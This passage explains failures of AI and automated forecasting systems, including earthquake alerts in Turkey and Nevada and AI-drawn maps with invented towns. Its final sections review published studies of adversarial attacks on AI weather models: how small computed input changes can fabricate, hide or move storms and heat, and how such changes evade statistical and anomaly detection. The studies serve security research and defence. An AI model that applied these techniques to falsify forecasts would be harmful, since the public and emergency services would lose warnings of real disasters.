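Better detection barely helps, because the false warnings come from the thousands of days when nothing happens. The false-alarm rate in the example is also stricter than it looks. A system that checks for earthquakes every second makes 86,400 checks a day, so to raise a false alarm on only 0.1% of days, it can make only one mistake in about 86 million checks.

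If one in five warnings is correct, a warning is worth sending when the harm it would prevent in a real event is more than about five times the burden of responding to it. A warning to crouch under a table for 20 seconds easily meets this threshold, but the case for a warning to evacuate a city is less clear because evacuating is far more disruptive.

### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

An earthquake sends out a fast P-wave, which does little damage, and a slower S-wave, which does much more. A system that detects the P-wave near the source can warn people further away before the S-wave arrives. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes how Google does this with the motion sensors in ordinary phones. When a stationary phone detects shaking, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which combines the signals from many phones and estimates the earthquake's position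 and magnitude. People get a "Be Aware" message if light shaking is expected where they are. If stronger shaking is expected, they get a "Take Action" alarm, which fills the screen and makes a loud sound even if the phone is set to Do Not Disturb.

On 6 February 2023, at 04:17, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southeastern Turkey. Google's Android alert system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 after 7.1 seconds and never went above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. Each whole step on the magnitude scale means about 32 times as much energy, so even the highest estimate understated the earthquake's energy by a factor of more than 20,000. The system sent the milder message to about half a million phones and the alarm to 469. Ten million people could have received the alarm, with up to 35 seconds to find safety, according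 to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Many of them were asleep, and only the alarm would have woken them. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake followed about nine hours later. The system estimated it at 6.1 and then 6.3, and sent the alarm to 8,158 phones.

Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well". Its researchers gave a different account more than two years later, in a paper written with university seismologists, Allen et al. (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*. They found three faults:

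- The program stopped updating its estimate ten seconds after the first detection. Engineers had chosen this limit because a few erratic phones could otherwise inflate the estimate and alert far too many people. This earthquake began slowly, so the estimate froze while the rupture was still growing.
- Many phones in the network were noisy and registered the shaking late.
- The milder message made phones vibrate, and a vibrating phone could not detect the earthquake. The first alerts therefore disabled some of the sensors that should have corrected them.

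The program now updates its estimate for 30 seconds and leaves out noisy phones, and alerts no longer make the detecting phones vibrate. When Google replayed the first earthquake with the new version, the system generated 10 million alarms and 67 million milder messages. A replay is a weak test because the engineers already knew which earthquake the system had to estimate correctly.

The system has since performed well in a live case. In April 2025 it detected a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Marmara Ereğlisi, also in Turkey, after 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% true positives and 99% precision. But the April earthquake released about 1/250 of the energy of the one in 2023, and the original error affected very large earthquakes. The magnitude 7.7 earthquake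 in Myanmar in March 2025 would be a better test. The BBC asked Google how the system had performed there but had received no reply when it published its story.

Google's description of the system mentions no machine learning, and all three faults lay in rules that engineers had set. A conventional network of seismometers would also have underestimated the first earthquake, though by much less. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) replayed recordings from Turkish stations through EPIC, a conventional algorithm that the US West Coast's warning system uses. EPIC issued its first alert after 4.6 seconds, and its magnitude estimate peaked at 6.7. It uses at most four seconds of data from each station after the P-wave arrives. In the opening seconds, the rupture was about as large as a magnitude 6.8 earthquake, so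 no algorithm could have determined the earthquake's final size from those seconds.

An estimate of 6.7 would still have been useful. Marcou and colleagues calculate that people in strongly shaken areas could have had up to 20 seconds' warning if the system had alerted everyone who could expect even weak or light shaking. A low alert threshold can partly make up for an underestimate, but it also means that many people who barely feel anything receive alerts.

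Phones could detect the same earthquake early enough to warn people, as a separate app, Earthquake Network, did after 12 seconds using signals from 20 phones. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that some users got up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking, but the app had only about 33,000 active users in Turkey.

### The false earthquake in Nevada

ShakeAlert, the West Coast system that uses EPIC, made the opposite mistake at 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, when it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (Fang, 2025) reports that phones received the alert as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed source, and that the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs ShakeAlert, cancelled it several minutes later. Robert de Groot, who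 leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that this was the first "through and through" false alert the system had delivered. In earlier mistakes, it had alerted more people than necessary.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. ShakeAlert had misread data from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and a fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient. The alert went out through the federal Wireless Emergency Alerts system, the MyShake app and phones' operating systems.

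EPIC waits for signals from at least four stations before it declares an earthquake. This is a strong safeguard as long as the stations fail independently. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a false signal at a given moment, the chance of all four doing so at once would be one in a trillion. If three of them shared a communications link that failed equally often, the chance would rise to one in a million. These figures are illustrative, but the same weakness affects any system that counts agreement between sensors without accounting for shared causes of failure.

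Waiting for data from more stations would make such errors rarer but leave people less time to take cover. USGS says it is changing how the software recognizes false triggers without slowing it down. According to a press report republished by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, California's governor linked the alert to federal job cuts, and the Interior Department replied that the cause was "purely technical". In its explanation, USGS identifies the equipment that failed but not why it failed.

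### Invented towns on a forecast map

Machine learning did cause a smaller failure the following month, in January 2026, when the National Weather Service's office in Missoula posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and indicated that "Whata Bod", just to the south, would miss the stronger gusts. Neither place exists, and several other names on the map were also invented or misspelled. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that a spokeswoman confirmed the office had used AI to create the base map. The office posted the forecast on a Saturday and deleted it that Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it.

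An ordinary mapping program copies place names from a database, but an image generator produces shapes and lettering that resemble the maps in its training data, so the letters may not spell the name of a real town. The agency attributed the error only to the base map, so the wind forecast itself may have been sound. But a forecast map is of little use to people who can't find their town on it. On a flood or tornado map, the same error could amount to a missed warning for everyone whose town's name was missing.

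This may not have been the first such incident. In November 2025 the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, posted a forecast image with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, although the agency did not confirm that AI had made it. The agency told the newspaper that it rarely uses AI in material for the public but does not forbid it. John Sokich, who worked at the agency for 45 years, said that its policy is to label experimental products, and he thought the missing label was an oversight. Somebody who knew the area would have noticed the mistake at once, so the practical safeguard is to have a person read the map before posting it, though several hundred employees had left the service over the previous year.

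### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Even when equipment works and checks are careful, AI weather models can miss the most dangerous events, because these may be stronger than anything in the models' training data. A physics-based model can still apply its equations to such a storm, but an AI model has to extrapolate from weaker ones and may fail.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training the AI model FourCastNet on data without strong storms. They started with the model's usual training data, the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2015. A tropical cyclone is stronger the lower the air pressure at its centre, so they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter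 of the data. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data, and on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting values.

They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on strong storms forecast these cyclones fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, cyclones almost stopped intensifying as they approached the 988-hectopascal limit, and their pressure barely fell below 980. Category 5 storms in this data set have pressures below 970. If a cyclone was already stronger than the limit at the start of a forecast, this version predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, its forecast would have led forecasters to expect a moderate Category 3 storm.

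The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. All three versions were similarly accurate for global weather and weaker cyclones. The restricted version also predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version did, and nothing in its output indicated that its intensity forecasts were unreliable.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin. A model trained without strong western Pacific cyclones could still predict some of them, presumably because it had learned from those in the Atlantic, and for 3 of 13 storms it did about as well as the full model. The training data always included deep winter storms at higher latitudes, with pressures well below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help. Such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released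 when water vapour condenses. The training data therefore need to include a strong event of the same physical kind, but it can come from another part of the world. The next record storm in the Atlantic may be less of a problem than the experiment with all strong cyclones removed would suggest.

### Record-breaking weather and the newest models

FourCastNet is now an old model, and the experiment was artificial. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on real record-breaking weather. A record was any value more extreme than all ERA5 values for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single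 event was often counted in many neighbouring cells.

Across all the weather of 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based model. For record-breaking events, the physics-based model did better at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event beat the old record, as though the forecasts had a soft upper limit. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, which limits the benefit of combining their forecasts.

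Other researchers dispute how much of this is the models' fault. The three AI models each give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which favours averages. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 °C, the best forecast by squared error is 38 °C. An evaluation of only the days that reached 40 °C would find this forecast two degrees too low every time. A forecaster who always predicted 40 °C would look perfect on those days despite doing poorly on all the others. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

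Zhang and colleagues tried to address this objection by repeating the comparison on cases where both GraphCast and the physics-based model had forecast a record, and by counting false alarms. The physics-based model still performed better. These checks do not fully answer the objection, because the physics-based forecast is one possible course of the weather, whereas GraphCast's is closer to an average of many.

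Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, compared the models by converting each single forecast into a range of probabilities, based on what was observed when that model forecast higher or lower values. They then scored the probabilities given to extreme values, including on days when no extreme occurred. GraphCast and Fuxi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. However, the conversion used observations from the same year as the test, so a forecaster could not have had these probabilities at the time. The result means that the models' output contains useful signs of a coming extreme, but a warning service that compares the raw temperature with a fixed threshold can still miss it, because the raw temperature is too low.

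Newer AI models produce ensembles, so they can be tested directly against a physics-based ensemble. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, both from Google, on heat over land in 2022. Their results contradict Zhang and colleagues, who had expected such models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same history. The most informative measure is the share of records that were hotter than every member of the ensemble, because in those cases a forecaster would have had no sign that such heat was possible.

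| Forecast | Heat records hotter than every member |
|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based ensemble, uncorrected | 39–45% |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |
| GenCast, operational version | 11–21% |

In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. But a simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did. The corrected ensemble forecast records more often than they occurred, while the AI models forecast them at close to the right frequency.

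The size of the AI advantage is uncertain. It depended on which reconstruction of the weather Wessel and colleagues treated as the truth. The advantage shrank when they used ERA5, and at some lead times it reversed. It returned when they compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations, but the AI ensembles still missed 50–52% of records entirely in that comparison, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. The study covers one year and one variable, and it used the physics-based ensemble on its older, coarser grid. Wessel and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out problems with events far outside the AI models' training data.

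ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, may have less trouble with heat than the older models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that AIFS showed almost no growing underestimate of the heat in the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, but that AI models understated extreme cold, such as the Texas freeze of February 2021, much more. If the tested version was trained on data up to 2022, as the operational one was, its training data included the heatwave, and the result is weak evidence of how it would handle events outside that data.

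The newest AI models have improved much more at predicting a cyclone's position than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. FGN predicted positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms where a comparison was possible. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI models' winds resembled those in ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone strength, even though Google had trained both models further on newer operational data.

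The Atlantic season of the same year had three Category 5 hurricanes, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Local 10 reported that Google DeepMind's model beat the National Hurricane Center's official intensity forecasts at most lead times. This seems to conflict with the finding by Chalumeau and colleagues, but the two tests measure different things. Chalumeau and colleagues took the highest wind from a grid with cells about 28 kilometres wide, which smooths the narrow ring of extreme wind around a hurricane's eye. The hurricane centre scores a single maximum wind speed for each storm. A user who reads wind from the gridded forecasts can therefore still miss the danger, even though Google's hurricane forecasts are among the best available.

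The gap that Zhang and colleagues measured has thus closed, and probably reversed, for record heat when forecasters use an ensemble, but it remains for peak cyclone winds on the grid. For a storm unlike any on record anywhere, the experiment by Sun and colleagues is still the most direct evidence. A physics-based forecast is worth running alongside newer models even if they don't share all of FourCastNet's weakness.

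### Trust after a false alarm

People who receive too many false warnings may start to ignore them or switch them off, as Android users can do with earthquake alerts. The available surveys suggest that people are fairly tolerant. More than 1.5 million people answered a questionnaire that Google attached to its alerts. Stogaitis reports that 85% found the alert very helpful, as did 79% of those who had felt no shaking. Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones* summarizes survey results in which 84% said they would trust the system more next time, although only 36% had received the alert before they noticed the shaking.

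These answers support low thresholds like those Marcou and colleagues tested, because they suggest that people do not mind a warning of shaking too weak to feel. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because the respondents had received alerts about real earthquakes and could confirm this from the news or from neighbours. People who had switched the alerts off could not take part, and those who found an alert useful were probably more willing to answer. The surveys also record what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at the next alert.

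There is less evidence about the effects of the Nevada alert. Six days after it, members of Congress wrote in a letter that it had confused the public and emergency managers (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). Confusion among emergency managers matters because they decide whether to send crews or stop trains. The letter has no data on whether the alert made anyone less likely to take cover.

Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that mistakes like the invented towns could make people distrust unrelated kinds of AI. The program that drew "Whata Bod" has little in common with the models that forecast the wind, but both are called AI and carry the same agency's name.

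Trust also depends on how quickly an operator explains a failure. USGS published a preliminary cause for the Nevada alert within six weeks. Google took more than two years to publish its analysis of the Turkish earthquakes, and Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was frustrated by the delay. Google describes its alerts as a supplement to national systems, but Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, worried that some governments might decide they need no system of their own because Google already provides one. Governments that rely on Google's system in this way need to know how often it fails.

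## Small input changes that produce false forecasts

Someone can also make an AI weather model give a false forecast by deliberately altering its input. Since 2025, three groups of researchers have done this in experiments with archived weather data and their own copies of published models, without interfering with any weather service.

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to a model's input, computed to push its output towards a chosen error. Most earlier research on them concerned programs that classify images, where a change too faint for a person to see can make the program mislabel a picture with high confidence. A weather model outputs numbers, so an attacker can aim for a particular temperature, wind speed or storm track.

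### Why a computed change does more than random noise

To train a model, a computer calculates the gradient, which lists how much the forecast error would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The computer can calculate the gradient because a neural network consists entirely of differentiable operations.

The same calculation works for the inputs. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and finds out how the forecast for one city would change if the present temperature, wind or pressure at any point on the globe were slightly different. A single backward pass through the model gives the answer for every input value at once. For very small changes, the effects simply add up:

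change in forecast ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here d is the change to each input value and w is the forecast's sensitivity to that input. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each with a sensitivity of 0.01 or −0.01, and each input changes by 0.01 °C. If the changes are randomly up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the forecast typically moves by about 0.01 °C. If every change has the same sign as the input's sensitivity, the effects add up, and the forecast moves by 1 °C.

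The advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of inputs, which is 100 in this example. A global weather state with five million values would give an advantage of about 2,200. Real models are more complicated because their sensitivities shift as the input changes, so attackers recalculate the gradient many times and adjust the input a little each time.

Computed input changes can steer a forecast more accurately than random noise. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to shift a global model's temperature forecasts by 9 to 10 °C at chosen places. They compared computed changes with random noise, using whichever of many noise samples came closest to the target. That noise altered the input about 20 times as much as the computed changes did, but its error at the target was still about 12 times as large.

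*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar but less convincing comparison for the AI model FourCastNet. FourCastNet's developers had added random noise to the starting state, with a standard deviation 0.3 times each variable's own, and found that the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the undisturbed forecast. This average understates the noise's effect, because opposite errors in individual forecasts cancel. The paper's attack, WAAPO, moved the forecast with changes whose total size was 0.565 times that of the noise when it altered surface temperature worldwide, and 0.105 times when it altered temperature only over South America.

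However, the noise covered all 20 of the model's variables everywhere, while WAAPO altered only one. Dividing the total by the number of values WAAPO altered gives a typical change of about 0.76 standard deviations in the worldwide case and 0.59 in the regional one, roughly twice the noise or more. Global surface temperature has a standard deviation of about 21 °C in Deng and colleagues' ERA5 data, so these changes would exceed 10 °C. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can steer FourCastNet, but not that small input changes are enough to do so.

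### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues set a much tighter limit in their study of GenCast, which uses the white-box threat model described earlier. The attacker always targets a particular region and might want to profit from a false wind forecast, cause panic with an invented storm, or leave people unprepared for a real one.

Imgrund and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the data from one satellite in polar orbit. The attacker could be the country that operates the satellite, or could gain control through an insider, a forged transmission, a break-in at a ground station or a flaw in the satellite itself. Because such a satellite scans the whole Earth, its data can influence the entire grid. The researchers think the attack is probably too difficult for ordinary criminals but within reach of a state.

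GenCast starts from two states of the atmosphere, so the attacker has to find two sets of changes, d₁ and d₂:

choose d₁ and d₂ to minimize A( f(X₁ + d₁, X₂ + d₂) )

so that, for each variable, the changes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of at most ε

X₁ and X₂ are the true states, f is the forecast model, and A is a score that falls as the forecast gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker defines A for a chosen place and quantity. To invent a storm over London, for example, the attacker could set A to minus the lowest wind speed predicted anywhere in a box around the city. Minimizing A then strengthens the predicted wind throughout the box. To hide a storm, the attacker would reverse the sign.

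The attacker would normally solve this with the gradient, but computing it for GenCast takes too much computation. The model needs 40 passes to remove the noise in each 12-hour step, so a two-day forecast takes 160 passes. To find how the last pass depends on the original input, a computer has to work backwards through all of them. The noise is also random, so a change that works with one draw may fail with the next.

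Earlier attacks on diffusion models avoided the long calculation by choosing one noise level at random and removing all the noise in a single pass. This gives unreliable guidance. When little noise remains, the forecast is almost finished and the input can hardly alter it. When much noise remains, the input can alter it greatly, but the result depends heavily on chance.

Imgrund and colleagues instead used a short chain of passes that always includes both a high and a low noise level. With two passes per step, a two-day forecast takes 8 passes, few enough to differentiate through. The chain only roughly approximates GenCast, so they used it to find the input changes and then tested them on the real model. When they replaced the chain with the single-pass method, the attack had only 34% of its original effect on rainfall, 59% on wind and 72% on temperature.

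They reasoned that one satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error, because about 100 satellites contribute to the European Centre's assimilation. To be cautious, they set ε, the limit on the size of the changes, at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the error of the short forecast that assimilation starts from. If that forecast is typically wrong by 1 °C, the limit is 0.0025 °C. The limit applies to each variable across the whole grid, so the changes may be larger in some places if they are smaller elsewhere.

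### Fabricated and hidden extremes

For the main experiment, the researchers drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres. These ranged from mid-sized cities such as Suez and Leipzig to Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City. For each place, they picked a random time in 2022 and altered the ERA5 data from two days earlier, trying separately to produce false forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain. They measured the effect as the median change in an ensemble of five GenCast forecasts on a one-degree grid, so the attack had to work despite the model's randomness.

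They describe an extreme as a value in the top 1% at a location, but the threshold they calculated is stricter. At each grid point, they took the 99th percentile of each year's largest departure from normal, then averaged these percentiles over the world. A value above that percentile is closer to a once-in-a-century event than to one day in a hundred. The threshold is also the same everywhere, so in a tropical city where the temperature hardly varies, a forecast had to be even more unusual to count as extreme.

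On average, the attack crossed this threshold with noise of about 0.08% for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain. At the 0.25% limit, it added an average of 30.7 metres per second (111 km/h) to the forecast wind speed, 24.6 °C to the temperature and 221 mm to the rainfall over 12 hours. Places further from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but even the most resistant needed less than the limit. Neither of two earlier attacks on diffusion models, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, could produce extreme wind or rain within the limit, and only DP-Attacker could produce extreme heat.

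Any forecaster would be suspicious of a forecast that suddenly turned 25 °C warmer, so the largest forecast changes are better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of what an attacker would choose. Smaller changes are more worrying because a forecast just past the threshold looks like a rare but possible event.

The researchers then tried to hide or move three real disasters, altering the data two and a half days before each one peaked:

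- Cyclone Amphan struck Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast had correctly predicted heavy rain, but after the attack the rain disappeared from the target region. In the false forecast, the storm rained itself out over the sea and weakened before it reached land, which is a believable course of events.
- For the European heat wave of 2006, they targeted only the eastern part, but the heat also vanished from neighbouring areas. The attack overshot and predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer. They note that an attacker could avoid this by asking for a specific temperature instead of the lowest possible one.
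- For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they lowered the predicted wind near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The predicted track moved to the new point. They had targeted only wind, but the centre of low pressure moved with it.

These three cases were hand-picked, so they show that an attack can hide a disaster but not how often it would succeed. Katrina and the heat wave also fall within GenCast's training period, which ended in 2018, so only Amphan tests the attack on a disaster that was not in the training data.

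It is also unclear why such tiny changes have such large effects. The atmosphere is chaotic, and some small disturbances do grow into different weather, so the model may be correctly predicting a storm that the altered state would cause in the real atmosphere. In that case, only the input is false. Or the changes may exploit patterns the model has learned that do not exist in nature. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) also uses GenCast, but it looks for changes that could physically occur and contrasts them with adversarial ones that "exploit model artifacts".

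Imgrund and colleagues could have tested which of the two explanations is right by starting a physics-based model from the altered states, but they did not report such a test. The second explanation seems more likely for the largest effects. Weather services routinely start ensembles from states that differ by far more than thousandths of a degree, and the resulting two-day forecasts for a city do not normally differ by 25 °C.

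### How much of the input the attack changes

In the experiment, the program could alter every value in both starting states, more than ten million numbers in all. The size of the changes was about 0.08% relative to the natural error. According to the paper's summary, the attack changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", comparable to the data from one satellite. This is easy to misunderstand, because the percentage describes the size of the changes rather than how many values changed.

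The researchers assume that controlling a satellite that supplies about 1% of the information is equivalent to adding noise of at most that relative size to the finished grid. In their threat model, the attacker can modify only a small fraction of the values at each grid point, but the optimization does not enforce this limit. It restricts only the average and the standard deviation. The experiment therefore shows that GenCast is vulnerable to very small, precisely chosen changes across the whole assimilated state, but not that someone could produce those changes by falsifying one measurement in a thousand. That also depends on what data assimilation does to false readings.

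The percentages have two possible meanings. Taken literally, the text limits the standard deviation of the added changes to 0.25% of the background error's, and the temperatures given above follow this reading. But the graphs label the same percentages "increase in noise", which could mean that the total noise grows by 0.25%. Because independent errors combine through their squares, the attacker could then add changes with a standard deviation of about 7% of the background error's. In the example, this would raise the limit from 0.0025 °C to 0.07 °C, which is 28 times as large but still small for a temperature measurement.

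The October 2025 conference version of the study reports the same effects and detection rates as the preprint that Imgrund and colleagues released in April. In their argument about satellites, they changed the share of the observation error that an average satellite accounts for from more than 1% to roughly 1%.

### Testing for the added noise

Changes this small would pass a weather service's ordinary quality control. Imgrund and colleagues therefore tested whether a better-informed defender could notice the extra noise. They assumed that the natural errors follow a bell curve and that the defender knows their variance exactly. When an attacker adds independent noise, the variances add:

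total variance = σ² + ε²

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural error. The defender measures the variance of the errors in the assimilated state and uses a chi-square test to judge whether it is higher than chance would explain. Even without an attack, the measured variance differs a little from the true one. For n independent values, the typical difference is √(2/n) of the variance, which is about 0.063% for five million values.

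Suppose σ is 1 °C. If we read "0.08% noise" literally, ε is 0.0008 °C and the total variance rises from 1 to 1.00000064. The table gives the increase for both readings.

| Noise figure in the study | Rise in variance if ε is this share of σ | Rise in variance if total noise grows by this share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.000025% | 0.10% |
| 0.08% | 0.000064% | 0.16% |
| 0.25% | 0.000625% | 0.50% |

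For each target, the researchers estimated the least noise that would produce an extreme forecast and the chance that the test would detect that noise. The test would detect their attack in 3.07% of cases for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. The older attacks need more noise and are easier to detect. The test would detect AdvDM in more than 99.9% of cases for all three variables, and DP-Attacker in about 95% of cases for wind and rain and 46% for temperature.

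These rates fit the second reading better. On the literal reading, noise of 0.08% raises the variance by only a thousandth of its ordinary chance variation, so the test would raise an alarm no more often than it does without an attack, and equally often for wind, temperature and rain. But the rate for rain is about 15 times lower than for the other two. On the second reading, the increase at 0.08% is about two and a half times the chance variation, so a test with a strict threshold would detect some attacks and miss most.

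The low detection rates apply to the smallest changes that produce an extreme, not to the changes that added 30.7 metres per second of wind. On the second reading, noise of 0.25% would raise the variance by eight times its chance variation, and the idealized defender would almost always notice it, but on the literal reading, this test would not detect even the strongest attack.

In practice, the size of natural errors changes with the weather and the instruments in use, and nobody knows it to within a tenth of a percent. A service that used this test would either miss the attack or raise constant false alarms.

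The test also measures only the amount of noise, not its pattern. Adversarial changes are not random, and they may break physical relationships, such as the one between wind and pressure, that natural errors mostly preserve. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that checks for such inconsistencies might work better. They tried only one kind of test, so their conclusion that statistical detection is not viable goes further than their evidence supports.

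### Attacks on other forecast models

FABLE, WAAPO and Cyc-Attack are designed to produce different kinds of false forecast, and they hide their input changes in different ways. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) presents Cyc-Attack, which is designed to redirect the forecast paths of tropical cyclones. All three methods assume white-box access to the forecast model.

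| Attack | Forecast model | Aim | Main limits on the input changes | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | GenCast | Create, hide or move an extreme event | Average of zero; noise of at most 0.25% | 100 places and 3 past disasters |
| WAAPO | FourCastNet | Make a 24-hour forecast resemble the weather four days later | One variable or region; smooth; no unusually large values | Illustrated examples |
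| FABLE | FourCastNet and CLCRN | Change one place by a chosen amount and leave others alone | At most 2.5 standard deviations; mostly in fine detail | 15,600 cases |
| Cyc-Attack | GraphCast | Move a cyclone's track | At most 3 standard deviations; mostly near the old and new tracks | 10 major cyclones |

The limits on the size of the input changes differ greatly. Imgrund and colleagues measure their changes against the error of a short forecast, while FABLE and Cyc-Attack measure theirs against the full natural range of each variable, which is much wider. The FABLE and Cyc-Attack limits are also maximums for single values, and most values change far less.

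WAAPO's smoothness rule makes the changes blend into their surroundings. Without it, the altered region stands out on a map as a patch. When Arif and colleagues altered temperature worldwide, FourCastNet's forecast came close to their target. When they altered it only over South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target. They suggest that the model dilutes a local change by mixing information between regions. They report no success rate over many dates, so it is unclear how typical either result is.

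FABLE is designed to alter the input so that the forecast matches the attacker's target at the chosen place and stays the same elsewhere. The altered input should also stay close to the original and keep the natural resemblance between neighbouring places and times. To achieve this, FABLE uses a wavelet transform, which separates the input into broad patterns and fine detail. For example, if two neighbouring temperatures are 20 and 22 °C, their average of 21 °C is the broad pattern, and the 1 °C by which each differs from it is the fine detail. If an attacker raises this difference to 1.1 °C, the temperatures become 19.9 and 22.1 °C, but the average is still 21 °C. FABLE separates the input in this way across latitude, longitude and time, and penalises changes to broad patterns more than changes to fine detail.

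Deng and colleagues compared FABLE with five other methods on four datasets, using five measures. FABLE came first in 11 of the 20 comparisons, mainly because it altered the input least. On global temperature, it changed the input by about 0.2 °C on average, less than half as much as the next best method, ALA. This makes FABLE's changes better concealed, but ALA brought the forecast about five times closer to the target and disturbed it less elsewhere.

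The models in this test were also far simpler than those weather services run. The researchers retrained FourCastNet to predict a single variable on a grid with cells more than 600 km wide at the equator. An attack on one variable does not have to keep temperature, wind and pressure consistent with one another, a requirement that Deng and colleagues name as a challenge for future versions.

Researchers tested three standard anomaly-detection programs on the altered inputs. One, based on principal component analysis (PCA), learns the main patterns in normal data and flags inputs that do not fit them, but it caught only 7% of FABLE's inputs. Another, Isolation Forest, caught 95%, but only 65% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and clean inputs, Isolation Forest also flagged about half of the clean ones, which is too many false alarms for a weather service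 to use it.

Cyc-Attack has to alter the output of two programs run in sequence. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather, and TempestExtremes then searches the forecast for cyclones. TempestExtremes applies fixed rules, such as looking for low pressure with a warm core, which have no usable gradient. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate TempestExtremes and used the network's gradient instead. Cyclones occupy less than 0.01% of the map at any time, so a poorly trained network either misses them or detects them all over the world. The researchers reduced this problem by training the network to recognize a small area around each storm as well as the exact point.

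The researchers tried the attack at two stages. Altering GraphCast's finished forecast was easier. For ten major cyclones and forecasts of nine and a half days, the attack produced 75% of the tracks they wanted, counting a track as a success if at least half of its points matched. ALA achieved 22%, and a method adapted from the GenCast study achieved 10%. But somebody who can edit a finished forecast has already broken into the forecasting system and may have simpler ways to do harm.

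Altering GraphCast's input is closer to the threat that Imgrund and colleagues describe. With this method, Cyc-Attack still produced 65% of the intended tracks, while ALA produced 4%. Success depended on how far the attack tried to move the storm. For Hurricane Zeta in 2020, it could remove the storm from the forecast or shift its track by an average of 180 or 240 km. At 480 km, only the first part of the false track appeared. At 755 km, the original storm vanished, but no storm appeared at the intended location. Hiding a cyclone was therefore easier than moving it far away. The researchers think that an attacker who alters the model's two input states has too little control over a 38-step forecast.

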